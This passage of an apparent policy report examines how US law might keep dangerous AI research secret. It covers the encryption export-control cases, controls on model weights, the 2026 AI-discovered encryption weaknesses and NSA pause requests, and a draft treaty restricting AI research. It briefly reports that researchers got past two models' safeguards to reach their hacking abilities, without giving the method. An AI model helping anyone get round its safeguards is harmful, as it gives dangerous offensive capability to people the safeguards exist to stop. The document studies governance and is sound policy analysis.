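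### *Bernstein* and the licensing of code

The most important ruling on these controls, the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), concerned Snuffle, a program Daniel Bernstein wrote as a doctoral student at Berkeley, partly to make a political point. The munitions rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which programmers use for tasks such as verifying digital signatures. These functions turn any input into a short, fixed-size output from which the input can't feasibly be recovered. Bernstein thought the distinction absurd because anyone could build an encryption system around a hash function, and Snuffle showed how. It lets two people who share a secret key converse privately, using the hash function to encrypt their messages one character at a time.

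Snuffle's source code took up fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until somebody added one. Later summaries tend to omit this detail. Grimmett refers to Bernstein's "encryption software", and Diffie and Landau refer to a new cryptographic algorithm. Bernstein wanted to publish a method for turning a component that was not export-controlled, the hash function, into a controlled product. A recipe for an agent could similarly be a method for combining parts that a team can already get.

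Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish. It told him he needed one for the source code, for a version of the code in plain English, and for a scientific paper about the method. After he sued, it said the paper had never needed one. A district judge ruled for him, first against the State Department's rules and then against the Commerce Department's. In May 1999 the appeals court agreed by two votes to one.

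The government argued that source code differs from blueprints, recipes and how-to manuals because it can control a computer even if the user learns nothing from it. Judge Betty Fletcher, writing for the majority, answered that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations. She also rejected the idea that even slight "direct functionality" could remove constitutional protection. She pointed out that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and said this should not give the government power to license speech.

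The majority found three defects in the licensing scheme:

1. It applied directly to scientific expression. Scientists needed permission before they published, and some people in the field had already begun to censor themselves.
2. It gave officials "boundless discretion". They could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy interests, and the rules gave no more specific test.
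3. It lacked procedural safeguards. Officials had to decide within 90 days or refer the application to the President, who had no deadline. Internal appeals only had to finish "within a reasonable time", and no court could review the final decision.

For the third defect, Fletcher used the test from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Supreme Court case on film censorship. Under that test, a licensing scheme must limit any restraint to a short, fixed period, it must provide quick court review, and the censor must go to court and prove its case. The encryption rules failed the first two requirements, so the majority did not need to decide whether the third applied.

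The ruling was narrower than its reputation suggests. Fletcher did not hold that all software is speech, and she expressed no opinion on object code. The government also did not argue that publishing Snuffle would immediately endanger the country, the kind of argument that had persuaded Judge Warren to stop the hydrogen bomb article. A licensing law with clear criteria, firm deadlines and access to a judge might have survived, which matters for any attempt to license AI research.

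Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, thought the majority had misunderstood how encryption code is used. A few academics discuss it, but nearly everyone else uses it to keep messages secret, so he saw exporting it as more like supplying a tool than making a statement. The rules covered hardware as well as software but not printed articles, which suggested to him that they were aimed at the tool. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules violated his own rights, but would not have struck down the whole scheme. Judge Myron Bright, who voted with Fletcher, saw merit in Nelson's view and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

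On 30 September 1999 the appeals court agreed to rehear Bernstein's case before a larger panel of judges and withdrew the earlier opinion, so it no longer counted as precedent. By then the government had announced looser rules, and in January 2000 the court sent the case back to the original three judges to reconsider under those rules. The next month, the Commerce Department told Bernstein that he could post his code.

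### *Karn* and *Junger*

The State Department let Philip Karn export a book that contained source code for encryption algorithms, but not the same code on a disk. Karn sued, and in 1996 a district court in Washington, D.C., sided with the government. It reasoned that officials were regulating the disk because it would help foreign intelligence targets encode their messages, regardless of the ideas the code expressed. Karn objected that the algorithms were already widely available abroad, or so weak that the NSA could break them. The judge called this a foreign policy dispute that courts should stay out of. In 1999, however, the court ordered a hearing on whether the disk and the printed code differed in any way that mattered to someone building a working system.

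Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website. Officials told him that he needed a licence for the programs but not for a textbook chapter containing code. A district judge upheld the rules in 1998, calling encryption source code "inherently functional". In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, reversed, holding that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. It also said the government must show that the harm is real and that the rule would reduce it.

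After the *Bernstein* opinion was withdrawn, *Junger* was the only appeals ruling from these cases that still stood. It gives code some protection but does not establish how much danger would justify a restriction. The Sixth Circuit sent that question back to the district court, along with the new export rules, and the case did not settle it.

### Why the government gave way

Export controls slowed the spread of encryption. Diffie and Landau think they prevented its widespread use for 40 of their 50 years, even though academics had been publishing the underlying ideas since the 1970s. A few large companies made most computer products, and they depended on their foreign customers.

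The internet undermined this arrangement. People needed encryption to shop and bank online, and customers around the world came to expect 128-bit keys because strong encryption seemed to cost no more than weak encryption. Open-source software made exports even harder to control, because volunteers in many countries wrote it together and shared the source code freely, so officials had no single manufacturer to license. If an American operating system was exported without encryption, a foreign programmer could add it.

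Evidence on foreign competition was less clear than the industry suggested. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found that controls had reduced American companies' share of the market for security software in 14 countries but had little or no effect in seven others. American suppliers were still keeping up with foreign demand overall. Competition probably mattered more by 2000. That June, the European Union announced that it would end controls on exports among its members and to close partners, and the United States matched the change the following month. European governments had become more interested in strong encryption after learning about ECHELON, an American-led network that intercepted commercial communications.

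The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) concluded that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. The panel that wrote it included many former officials, and 13 of its 16 members had security clearances, so the government could not easily dismiss them as uninformed. The government still kept its policy of promoting key recovery for two more years.

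Congress was a more serious threat to the controls. In 1999 a bill to relax them passed all five House committees that reviewed it, though Grimmett notes that two rewrote it to permit strict controls. Diffie and Landau believe the administration changed the rules itself so that it would not lose control to a new law. They add that Vice President Al Gore, who announced the change that September, needed Silicon Valley's support for his presidential campaign. The armed forces also wanted to buy cheap commercial software with good security, and companies had little reason to make it if they could not export it.

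Pressure from commerce and the internet would probably have ended the key-length limits without any litigation, even though the *Bernstein* ruling came only four months before Gore's announcement. The government had been loosening the limits since 1992, and it had won in *Karn* and in the first round of *Junger*. The courts' influence is easier to see in the special treatment of source code. The 2000 rules let people post freely available encryption code on the web as long as they notified the Commerce Department. This gave Bernstein most of what he had asked for and spared the government a possible defeat in the Supreme Court.

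The government also kept the controls it valued most. Products that protect national communications networks, which are the NSA's main targets, did not qualify for the looser rules on retail goods, and many sales to foreign governments still needed a licence.

### What export law reaches today

The deemed-export rule that applied to the bird flu researchers covers controlled technology and source code in general. Discussing either with a foreign colleague in the United States, or showing it to them on a screen, can count as an export. Published information and fundamental research are generally exempt.

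As with the laboratory's warning, a company may therefore need a licence to tell a few foreigners about a controlled design but not to publish it. In the 1990s officials prevented this for encryption software by denying it the exemption for publicly available material. The export rule therefore required a licence to publish such software, which led Bernstein to sue.

In January 2025 the Commerce Department extended export controls to model weights. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued by its Bureau of Industry and Security, covered only certain advanced models whose developers kept the weights private. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), exporters would have needed a licence to send those weights to any destination, with exceptions for some users and countries. Companies were due to comply with most of the rule from 15 May. Shortly before then, the responsible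 under secretary told officials not to enforce the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

The control on weights stayed in the regulations for 18 months after its rescission was announced. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a new rule formally removed it on 19 November 2026. The same rule tightened hardware controls. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

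Officials had also tried controlling a model by letter. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites reports that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards and gained access to the models' full hacking abilities. Anthropic could not quickly block only foreigners, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5.

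The letter took effect much faster than a new regulation could have, but its legal basis was uncertain. In three earlier opinions, the department had advised that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. By the end of June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the directive.

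### The recipe under export law

The 2025 control on weights would not have covered the laboratory's recipe, which is a text about how to build an agent and contains no weights. It might have covered the predictor, if the predictor was advanced enough and the laboratory kept its weights private. The reasoning in the Anthropic letter goes further, because officials who can license access to a model can decide which foreigners may ask it questions, and would then control some design findings without having to identify them.

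To control the recipe itself, the Commerce Department would need to list agent designs as a technology, which the regulations define as information required to develop, produce or use a product. The recipe and the repair in the laboratory's warning both fit that definition well. The regularity, a general truth about which designs improve with more computing power, probably does not fit it. The table covers the case where the department has listed agent designs and the ordinary exemptions apply.

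| What happens to the unpublished recipe | Would export law control it? |
|---|---|
| It stays in the laboratory's log, and only American staff read it | No |
| A foreign engineer reads it in the laboratory's American office | Yes, as a deemed export |
| The laboratory emails it to a team abroad | Yes |
| The laboratory sells it to an American company with American staff | No |
| The laboratory posts it on a public website | No, unless officials withhold the exemption as they did for encryption |
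| A foreign laboratory reaches the same design independently | No |

Such a rule would therefore not cover a dangerous group inside the United States, and would give the laboratory a reason to publish the recipe in full.

Officials would also struggle to describe what they were controlling. Key length was a crude measure of encryption, but anyone could check it, and agent designs have no equally simple measure. The predictor's score, which estimates whether a design will work, would be a poor substitute because two predictors could score the same design differently, and a laboratory could avoid any threshold by building promising designs without having them scored.

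Encryption companies applied for export licenses because they wanted to sell their products abroad. A laboratory that uses the recipe only to build agents for its own use has no export to declare, and officials might never learn that the recipe exists.

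## What happened when AI found weaknesses in encryption in 2026?

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. US officials learned of the findings because the companies told them. The companies and the government then decided, mostly in private, how to handle the findings and how much to tell the public. This was the first large case of AI finding dangerous knowledge, and it is the closest parallel so far to a laboratory that has used its predictor to identify a workable recipe for building an agent.

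### From private talks to a public warning

Much of the encryption on the internet relies on RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two public-key methods. Both depend on mathematical problems that, as far as anyone had shown, ordinary computers could not solve in a useful time. A large quantum computer could solve them, so the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has issued replacement standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is based on different problems. The move to these standards was slow. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that in June President Trump gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish the move, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems.

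*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks about AI and encryption had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, that they were progressing much faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. The companies thought they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, but they had not done so. This fits the later announcement of "weaknesses", because an attack can be faster than any known before and still too slow to use.

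The administration asked the companies to pause this work. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did, but two anonymous sources told Reuters that all three had (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). One source said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had largely stopped in November. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a slightly different account from The New York Times, in which the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop and to leave any further research to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. Some work might therefore have continued under the NSA's supervision.

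Anthropic also had separate results on lattices, which are regular grids of points. In hundreds of dimensions, it is very hard to find, for example, the grid point nearest to a given position. Several of NIST's new standards depend on problems like this. Anthropic shared the results with the US government and a group of outside cryptographers, then published them a few days before the government's warning. It said they had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in one class of lattices. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, points out that weakening a mathematical assumption does not necessarily break the systems built on it. Rumours still spread that Anthropic had broken RSA.

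On 2 December the NSA told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than even the companies had anticipated. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity offices said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some encryption in current use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, backed the call to switch. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, a mathematician told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare". On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that the discoveries were theirs.

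The public learned of the pauses only from the press. The Information reported on OpenAI first, followed by the New York Times on the NSA's request to OpenAI and Anthropic, and then Reuters on Google (Constantin, 2026, *NSA AI cryptography curbs*). The reports all came out within about a week.

### What the public learned, and what it could work out

In their joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI each published, the companies disclosed that:

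- researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately, in recent months
- the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed
- NIST's post-quantum standards did not share them, and they had nothing to do with Anthropic's lattice papers
- both companies would move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned

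The two companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They also did not name the affected algorithms or say how much faster an attack had become or whether both had found the same weakness.

Outsiders began to fill these gaps before the joint statement appeared, using the NSA's advice on what to replace. The agency had told operators to find and remove several methods it does not approve for government systems, including some that secure websites and cryptocurrencies, but it did not call any of them broken. It also suggested that larger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, might work temporarily.

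*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects the reactions. Filippo Valsorda concluded from the NSA's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than thought, while RSA might be fine for now. He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because AI companies had made the discovery and the NSA mentioned no great advance in quantum machines. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, told people to assume that the problem affected both RSA and elliptic curves. According to Faisal, the Financial Times reported that RSA-2048, a common version, was not broken. Officials have not confirmed any of these guesses about elliptic curves.

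Attackers can use advice about which encryption to replace to find weaknesses. Nuclear officials try to avoid this problem with their no-comment rule, but following that rule here would have left everyone using weak encryption without knowing it was weak. The vague warning got people to act. Within hours, someone moved 50 bitcoins from each of four wallets, untouched for nearly 17 years, to a more secure type of address.

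The companies and the government also managed a kind of limited distribution, which American officials could not arrange for the bird flu papers in 2012. They briefed Prince, and British officials confirmed knowing of an undisclosed discovery. It probably helped that a few large companies handle much of the internet's encryption and can replace an algorithm without knowing how to attack it. The flu experts, by contrast, needed the methods themselves. Smaller organisations got only the public advice and have to guess which of their systems to replace first.

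### Restrictions, requests and proposals

By 7 December, the companies had announced restrictions, the government had reportedly made requests, and the NSA was reportedly considering rules.

| Measure | Origin | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold methods and discovery dates; restrict access to the findings | The companies, in close consultation with the government | Announced |
| Tighten security around the most capable models | The companies | Announced |
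| Stop commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks | The companies | Safeguards increasing |
| Pause AI-powered cryptography research | NSA request | Three companies have paused, according to Reuters' sources |
| Leave further research to a small team working with the NSA | NSA request | Reported by the New York Times |
| Require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry | NSA proposal | Under consideration |
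| Give the NSA a first look at significant findings | NSA proposal | Under consideration |
| Limit how far commercial users can probe algorithms for weaknesses | NSA proposal | Under consideration |

The companies' safeguards resemble the predictor's guardrail, and the last proposal in the table would let the government influence how strict those safeguards are. The first-look proposal resembles the voluntary scheme under which cryptographers sent the NSA their papers in the early 1980s, but the cryptographers could ignore the agency's advice.

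It is hard to judge how voluntary the pauses were. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to a secret regulatory regime, but names no models and says the reasons for keeping it quiet are unclear. If the report is right, a company awaiting a decision on its next model would have strong reason to agree to a request about cryptography. In June, Anthropic had already switched off two models after an export-control letter from the Commerce Department.

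No legal basis for the pauses or the proposals is publicly known. The NSA has shared its proposed rules with the companies, but Reuters could not determine whether they would be formal requirements, how the government would impose them, or which agency would enforce them. No existing secrecy law clearly applies. The findings come from private companies and do not concern nuclear technology, patent secrecy orders require a patent application, and export law does not stop Americans from doing research within the United States.

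The simplest way to bring the work under ordinary classification would be a government contract. If the small team that the NSA reportedly wants worked under one, officials could classify its results and require clearances. Reuters notes that the government often requires clearances for private employees on sensitive government work but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. A compulsory rule for companies without such a contract would need some other legal authority and would have to survive a challenge as a prior restraint.

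### Who should decide, and does a pause help?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks the government should decide how researchers do this work and "who sees what when". He said on a podcast on 6 December that code-breaking is a "huge national security issue" and that the government had "correctly" claimed these decisions for itself. But he also called encryption "a little bit of special case", because the government has a strong interest in it. His argument therefore does not automatically extend to agent designs, although officials could claim a strong interest in those too.

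VandeHei reports that intelligence officials had a more specific reason for the pause, which was that they feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. A pause helps prevent theft, since nobody can steal a method that nobody has developed, but it does much less to stop a foreign laboratory from finding the same weakness with its own model. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." He expects the NSA's plan to fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not.

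The joint statement contains a similar objection, worded more politely. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and because cryptographers trust a system only after it has survived repeated attempts to break it. They cite Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, for the view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that stress-testing makes cryptography stronger. According to EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026), Goldwasser thinks the findings call for more adaptable defences but do not show that current encryption is failing.

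Critics of the NSA's proposals also distrust its judgment. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, recalls the Clipper Chip, a 1993 government plan for encryption hardware whose keys officials would hold. An outside researcher, Matt Blaze, found a serious vulnerability in it. Castro also cites the 2013 disclosure that the NSA had secretly influenced a NIST standard for generating keys, as part of an effort to weaken cryptographic protections. NIST later withdrew the algorithm. This history matters most for the first-look proposal, because the NSA also breaks foreign codes and so could have a reason to keep a new weakness to itself. In December 2026, however, it warned the public earlier than the companies expected.

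Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that large companies and independent experts agree that research controls would damage national security. Part of the damage would fall on foreign staff, because American AI companies employ experts from many countries and, under a clearance rule, would have to seek exemptions or limit important research to Americans. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work if it were classified. The Livermore physicists also needed clearances to possess their own bomb design, but they knew that when they joined the project, whereas these cryptographers took jobs at private companies.

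The pause has already set Anthropic back nearly two months, according to one of the sources, who added that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The company has probably lost less than the two-thirds of its lead that these figures suggest, because the 90 days refers to general ability and the companies have paused only their cryptography work. The more certain loss is knowledge of which systems are weak, which both attackers and defenders want.

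The pause seems especially hard to justify for research on lattices. The government is urging everyone to move to new standards, several of which rely on lattices, while Anthropic, which has just published results that lower its confidence in some lattices, has reportedly paused its cryptography research. Those results broke nothing, and the NSA left its advice on the lattice standards unchanged. But if the new standards do have a serious flaw, finding it before the world has finished adopting them would cause much less disruption. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the current national strategy as the pause plus "cryptic announcements about unknown breakthroughs". That strategy might be a reasonable stopgap for some months, while defenders replace the weakest systems, but as a permanent policy it would leave much of the testing to other countries.

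### What carries over to agent designs

The separate discoveries at Anthropic and OpenAI are evidence that laboratories with similar models will make similar findings, but they do not prove that a secret will be rediscovered quickly. The companies have not said that they found the same weakness, and two American companies with comparable resources are more alike than either is to a typical foreign laboratory. Still, both found weaknesses while testing what their new models could do, which suggests that the next discovery depends mostly on when another laboratory's models become good enough and whether it uses the computing power to look. The announcement will also help others look, because they now know there is something to find.

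The same reasoning applies to the recipe. Another laboratory with an equally accurate predictor and a program proposing thousands of designs a day could reach something close to it without stealing anything. Secrecy would then delay its spread by roughly the time that laboratory needs to catch up, perhaps less if news of a successful design gets out.

A delay is useful if it gives someone time to fix the problem. In the encryption case, NIST had published new standards before the discovery, so the companies could tell people to adopt them without explaining why. The purpose of secrecy was then to protect old systems until their owners replaced them. But the timing is tight. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish in the first half of 2027, while federal agencies' deadlines for their most important systems are in 2030 and 2031. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted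 messages to read later. New encryption can't protect messages they have already recorded, so the method of attack will stay dangerous for as long as the contents of those messages are sensitive.

Of the laboratory's three findings, the warning is most like the encryption weaknesses because it concerns a fault in something many companies already use and comes with a repair. The laboratory could brief the largest operators, publish the repair, and withhold the exact conditions that make the agents fail. As with the NSA's advice, a careful reader might work out the fault from the repair, so the operators would need to act quickly.

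Switching to a different standard can't protect the world from a dangerous new agent, and the recipe for building one exposes no old system that its owners could retire. Officials who kept the recipe secret would have to say what they wanted the time for, such as building defences against such agents or securing the chips needed to run them. Without a task like that, they would have no obvious date for ending the secrecy.

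It is also harder to tell whether an agent design should be kept secret than whether an attack on encryption should be. Mathematicians can check an attack by following the argument or trying it on small keys, without decrypting anyone's real messages. A predictor's score for an agent design is only a probability, and the direct way to check it is to build the agent.

A pause would also be more disruptive for a laboratory whose purpose is to study agents than for the companies. The companies could stop asking their models about encryption and still sell nearly everything else those models do. If the laboratory stopped asking about agent designs, it would have to stop most of its work, including any search for a safe agent.

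## What would a secrecy law for AI research cover, and would US courts allow it?

No existing secrecy law clearly covers the laboratory's recipe, but several researchers have described what a law written for AI research might contain. Some proposals would make dangerous findings secret after they are discovered, while a draft treaty would stop people from looking for them.

### A draft treaty

The proposed treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The coalition would ban training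 runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². It would also restrict research, which Scher and colleagues admit is "normally a bad idea".

They think limits on computing would not stay effective without limits on research. By the estimate they use, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the computation needed would fall a hundredfold in a little over four years, and a training run too small to need approval could then produce what only a banned run can produce now. A single discovery can speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, which equals roughly two years of progress.

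Article VIII of the draft lists four kinds of restricted research:

1. improvements to training methods that would significantly raise the abilities of general-purpose AI towards superintelligence, or dramatically reduce the computing it needs
2. training methods that work outside monitored facilities or get around the computing limits
3. advances in manufacturing AI chips
4. designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

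Research for a particular application, such as medical diagnosis, would stay unrestricted if it does not advance general AI abilities. An international Research Controls division would sort restricted research into "controlled", which governments must monitor and open to review, and "prohibited", which they must prevent. Governments could not assist prohibited research in any way, including by teaching or publishing it. The division could change the definitions as AI changes.

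Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act as precedent for restricting information before anyone creates it, though they call the Act's application to private research "a matter of unresolved constitutionality". Their draft treaty goes further than the Act, which lets a private citizen discover Restricted Data but not communicate it. Under Article VIII, doing prohibited research would itself be a violation, so the laboratory could break the rule by running its predictor overnight, before anyone had read the results. Each country would set up a secure way to report and contain "inadvertent discoveries", but a laboratory that asks 10,000 questions a day about agent designs would struggle to argue that it found the recipe inadvertently.

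The recipe fits the first kind of restricted research if the agent is general-purpose. Scher and colleagues say the ban must cover advances in running trained models as well as in training them, so a method for keeping track of a long task would count. An agent that could only manage a warehouse would probably be exempt.

The regularity is a harder case because it describes how existing designs behave without improving any of them. But Article VIII applies to research that "would materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), and knowing which designs keep improving would help a well-funded group develop ASI. The division could reasonably treat the regularity as controlled.

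The warning could fall under Article VIII, although it seems safe to leave unrestricted because it describes a fault and how to fix it. Fixing the fault also makes the agent more capable, and the article exempts applications but not safety research.

### A secrecy law for the United States

A treaty cannot override the First Amendment in American courts, so the United States would also need a domestic law that those courts could uphold. Mark and Scher examine a law under which Congress would authorise agencies to classify kinds of AI research, including research done outside government. People who published the classified research would face consequences like those for publishing other classified information. Aaron Scher also worked on the treaty proposal.

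Mark and Scher recommend that the law focus on dangers that pose a "direct, immediate, and irreparable threat to public safety". They define the secret by its likely harm and do not list topics to classify. Only the recipe is a serious candidate under that definition. The regularity could contribute to harm only after someone had invested in a design and built it. The warning might qualify until the companies running the faulty agents had installed the repair.

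In 2021, a secrecy law for AI research seemed unlikely. *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung et al., 2021), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, ranked ten powers by how likely the US government was to use them on AI for national security. It ranked federal research funding first and the born-secret rule last. Four of the ten powers could keep findings from spreading.

| Power | Rank in 2021 | Likelihood of use, as judged in 2021 | Since then |
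|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | 3 | Already in use, with more likely | A rule on model weights, removed in November 2026; the June 2026 letter to Anthropic |
| Secrecy orders on patent applications | 6 | Extensive use highly unlikely outside a security crisis | 356 new orders on all subjects in fiscal 2024 |
| Voluntary screening of papers | 7 | Unlikely without much greater security concerns | NSA reportedly considering a first look at cryptography findings |
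| Born-secret rule | 10 | Very unlikely without much greater security concerns | No such rule for AI |

Fischer and colleagues put the born-secret rule last for several reasons. When Congress adopted it, the government paid for nuclear research and had already made it secret, whereas private companies do most leading AI research. AI researchers were used to publishing openly. Many legal experts would consider the rule unconstitutional, and companies might sue or move abroad.

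The argument from openness is weaker now. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda that lists the born-secret doctrine among precedents worth studying, notes that companies increasingly do not publish their algorithmic insights, for commercial reasons. Fischer and colleagues also knew of few if any AI results that the government would have wanted to block, but the encryption weaknesses of 2026 are clearly such results. However, AI research is still mostly done outside government, and the constitutional objection is as strong as before.

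### Why a ban on publication is so hard to defend

According to Mark and Scher, a law that classifies research is a "classic" prior restraint, because it forbids people to publish particular information. They distinguish it from an "administrative" prior restraint, which requires people to get a licence before they publish. Courts presume that classic prior restraints are unconstitutional.

The presumption against prior restraints goes back to *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state law that officials had used to shut down a newspaper. The Court said the chief purpose of press freedom was to prevent such restraints. It allowed a few exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

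In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, Justice Potter Stewart, writing for himself and one other justice, said he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. The Court's short joint opinion said only that the government had not met its heavy burden, though Mark and Scher treat Stewart's test as the Court's own. Judge Warren used Stewart's test when he stopped the hydrogen bomb article in 1979, so a court would probably consider it for AI research too.

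Classifying a document does not by itself stop anyone outside the government from publishing it. The Pentagon Papers were already classified when *The New York Times* obtained them, and the government had to go to court to halt publication. If the laboratory insisted on publishing its recipe, officials would have to persuade a judge that this particular text was dangerous enough to block.

Punishing the laboratory after it publishes would avoid the presumption against prior restraints. But Mark and Scher explain that a trial over leaked secrets may reveal more of them as evidence, so officials often settle for internal discipline. Prosecutions for leaking Restricted Data are especially rare. To convict someone of publishing a dangerous agent design, prosecutors might have to show that the design works. Nuclear officials use their no-comment rule to avoid giving that kind of confirmation.

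The recipe would easily meet the "irreparable" part of the test, because nobody can take back a text that has spread. But the harm is not "immediate" if a team must first obtain chips and train the agent, and not very "direct" if it depends on a stranger's decision to misuse the design. Mark and Scher think judges would want hard evidence. The government could point to what nuclear bombs had done, but when Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025, there had been no comparable demonstration of destruction by AI.

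A predictor could supply its own estimate of the chance that publication leads to harm, which would be an unusual kind of evidence. In LawZero's toxin example the estimate was 30 percent, which was enough for the guardrail to withhold the answer. A 30 percent chance does not mean harm will "surely" happen, so a judge who took Stewart's wording seriously would probably let the laboratory publish the recipe. But Warren also compared the harm from two possible mistakes. On that reasoning a 30 percent chance of catastrophe would be more than enough, and a judge who followed it might well stop publication.

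### Licences, algorithms and weights

Licensing is easier to defend, provided the scheme has clear standards and the safeguards required by *Freedman v. Maryland*, such as quick access to a court. Mark and Scher think a licensing system for releasing AI models could meet these conditions.

Judges would also ask whether the rule depends on what people say. In Mark and Scher's example, a ban on cannabis images in public service announcements is content-based because it singles out a subject, while a ban on all public service announcements on television after 10 p.m. is content-neutral. A content-based rule must pass "strict scrutiny", meaning it must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it. A content-neutral rule needs only an important interest and a looser fit. A rule on publishing agent designs would almost certainly be content-based.

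Mark and Scher think that national security could satisfy strict scrutiny. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on supporting terrorist groups even when the support was teaching them law and peaceful conflict resolution. The government did not have to prove that the groups were about to attack the United States, so a future, uncertain harm can be a compelling reason for restricting speech. But the ban concerned help given to named organisations, and the Court left people free to speak independently, so *Holder* supports a law against giving the recipe to a terrorist group much more strongly than a law against posting it online.

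Courts have been more willing to accept rules about what software does. In 2008 a district court let the government prosecute an engineer for illegally exporting software that simulates nuclear reactors, rejecting the defence that code is speech. Mark and Scher also cite rulings that upheld restrictions on code for making untraceable guns.

Mark and Scher conclude from such cases that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not model weights. People write algorithms as readable code, discuss them and teach them to students, whereas weights are trillions of numbers that instruct a machine and that nobody discusses individually. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit refused to protect in *Bernstein*. That overstates the ruling, since the court expressed no opinion on object code and later withdrew the decision. Their distinction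 is still plausible, because a person can learn something by reading an algorithm and almost nothing by reading weights.

If they are right, the government could restrict the predictor's weights more easily than the recipe, which is a text that engineers can read, criticise and improve, much like a scientific paper. Mark and Scher note that the recipe's commercial setting might reduce its protection somewhat, but a laboratory that published it for other researchers would look more like Bernstein than like a company selling a product.

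### Why Congress would have to act

The President could not simply order agencies to classify private AI research. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court relied on this doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use a general clean-air law to shift electricity generation away from coal. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court also told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI regulation is a major question, and they find no agency with the necessary authority.

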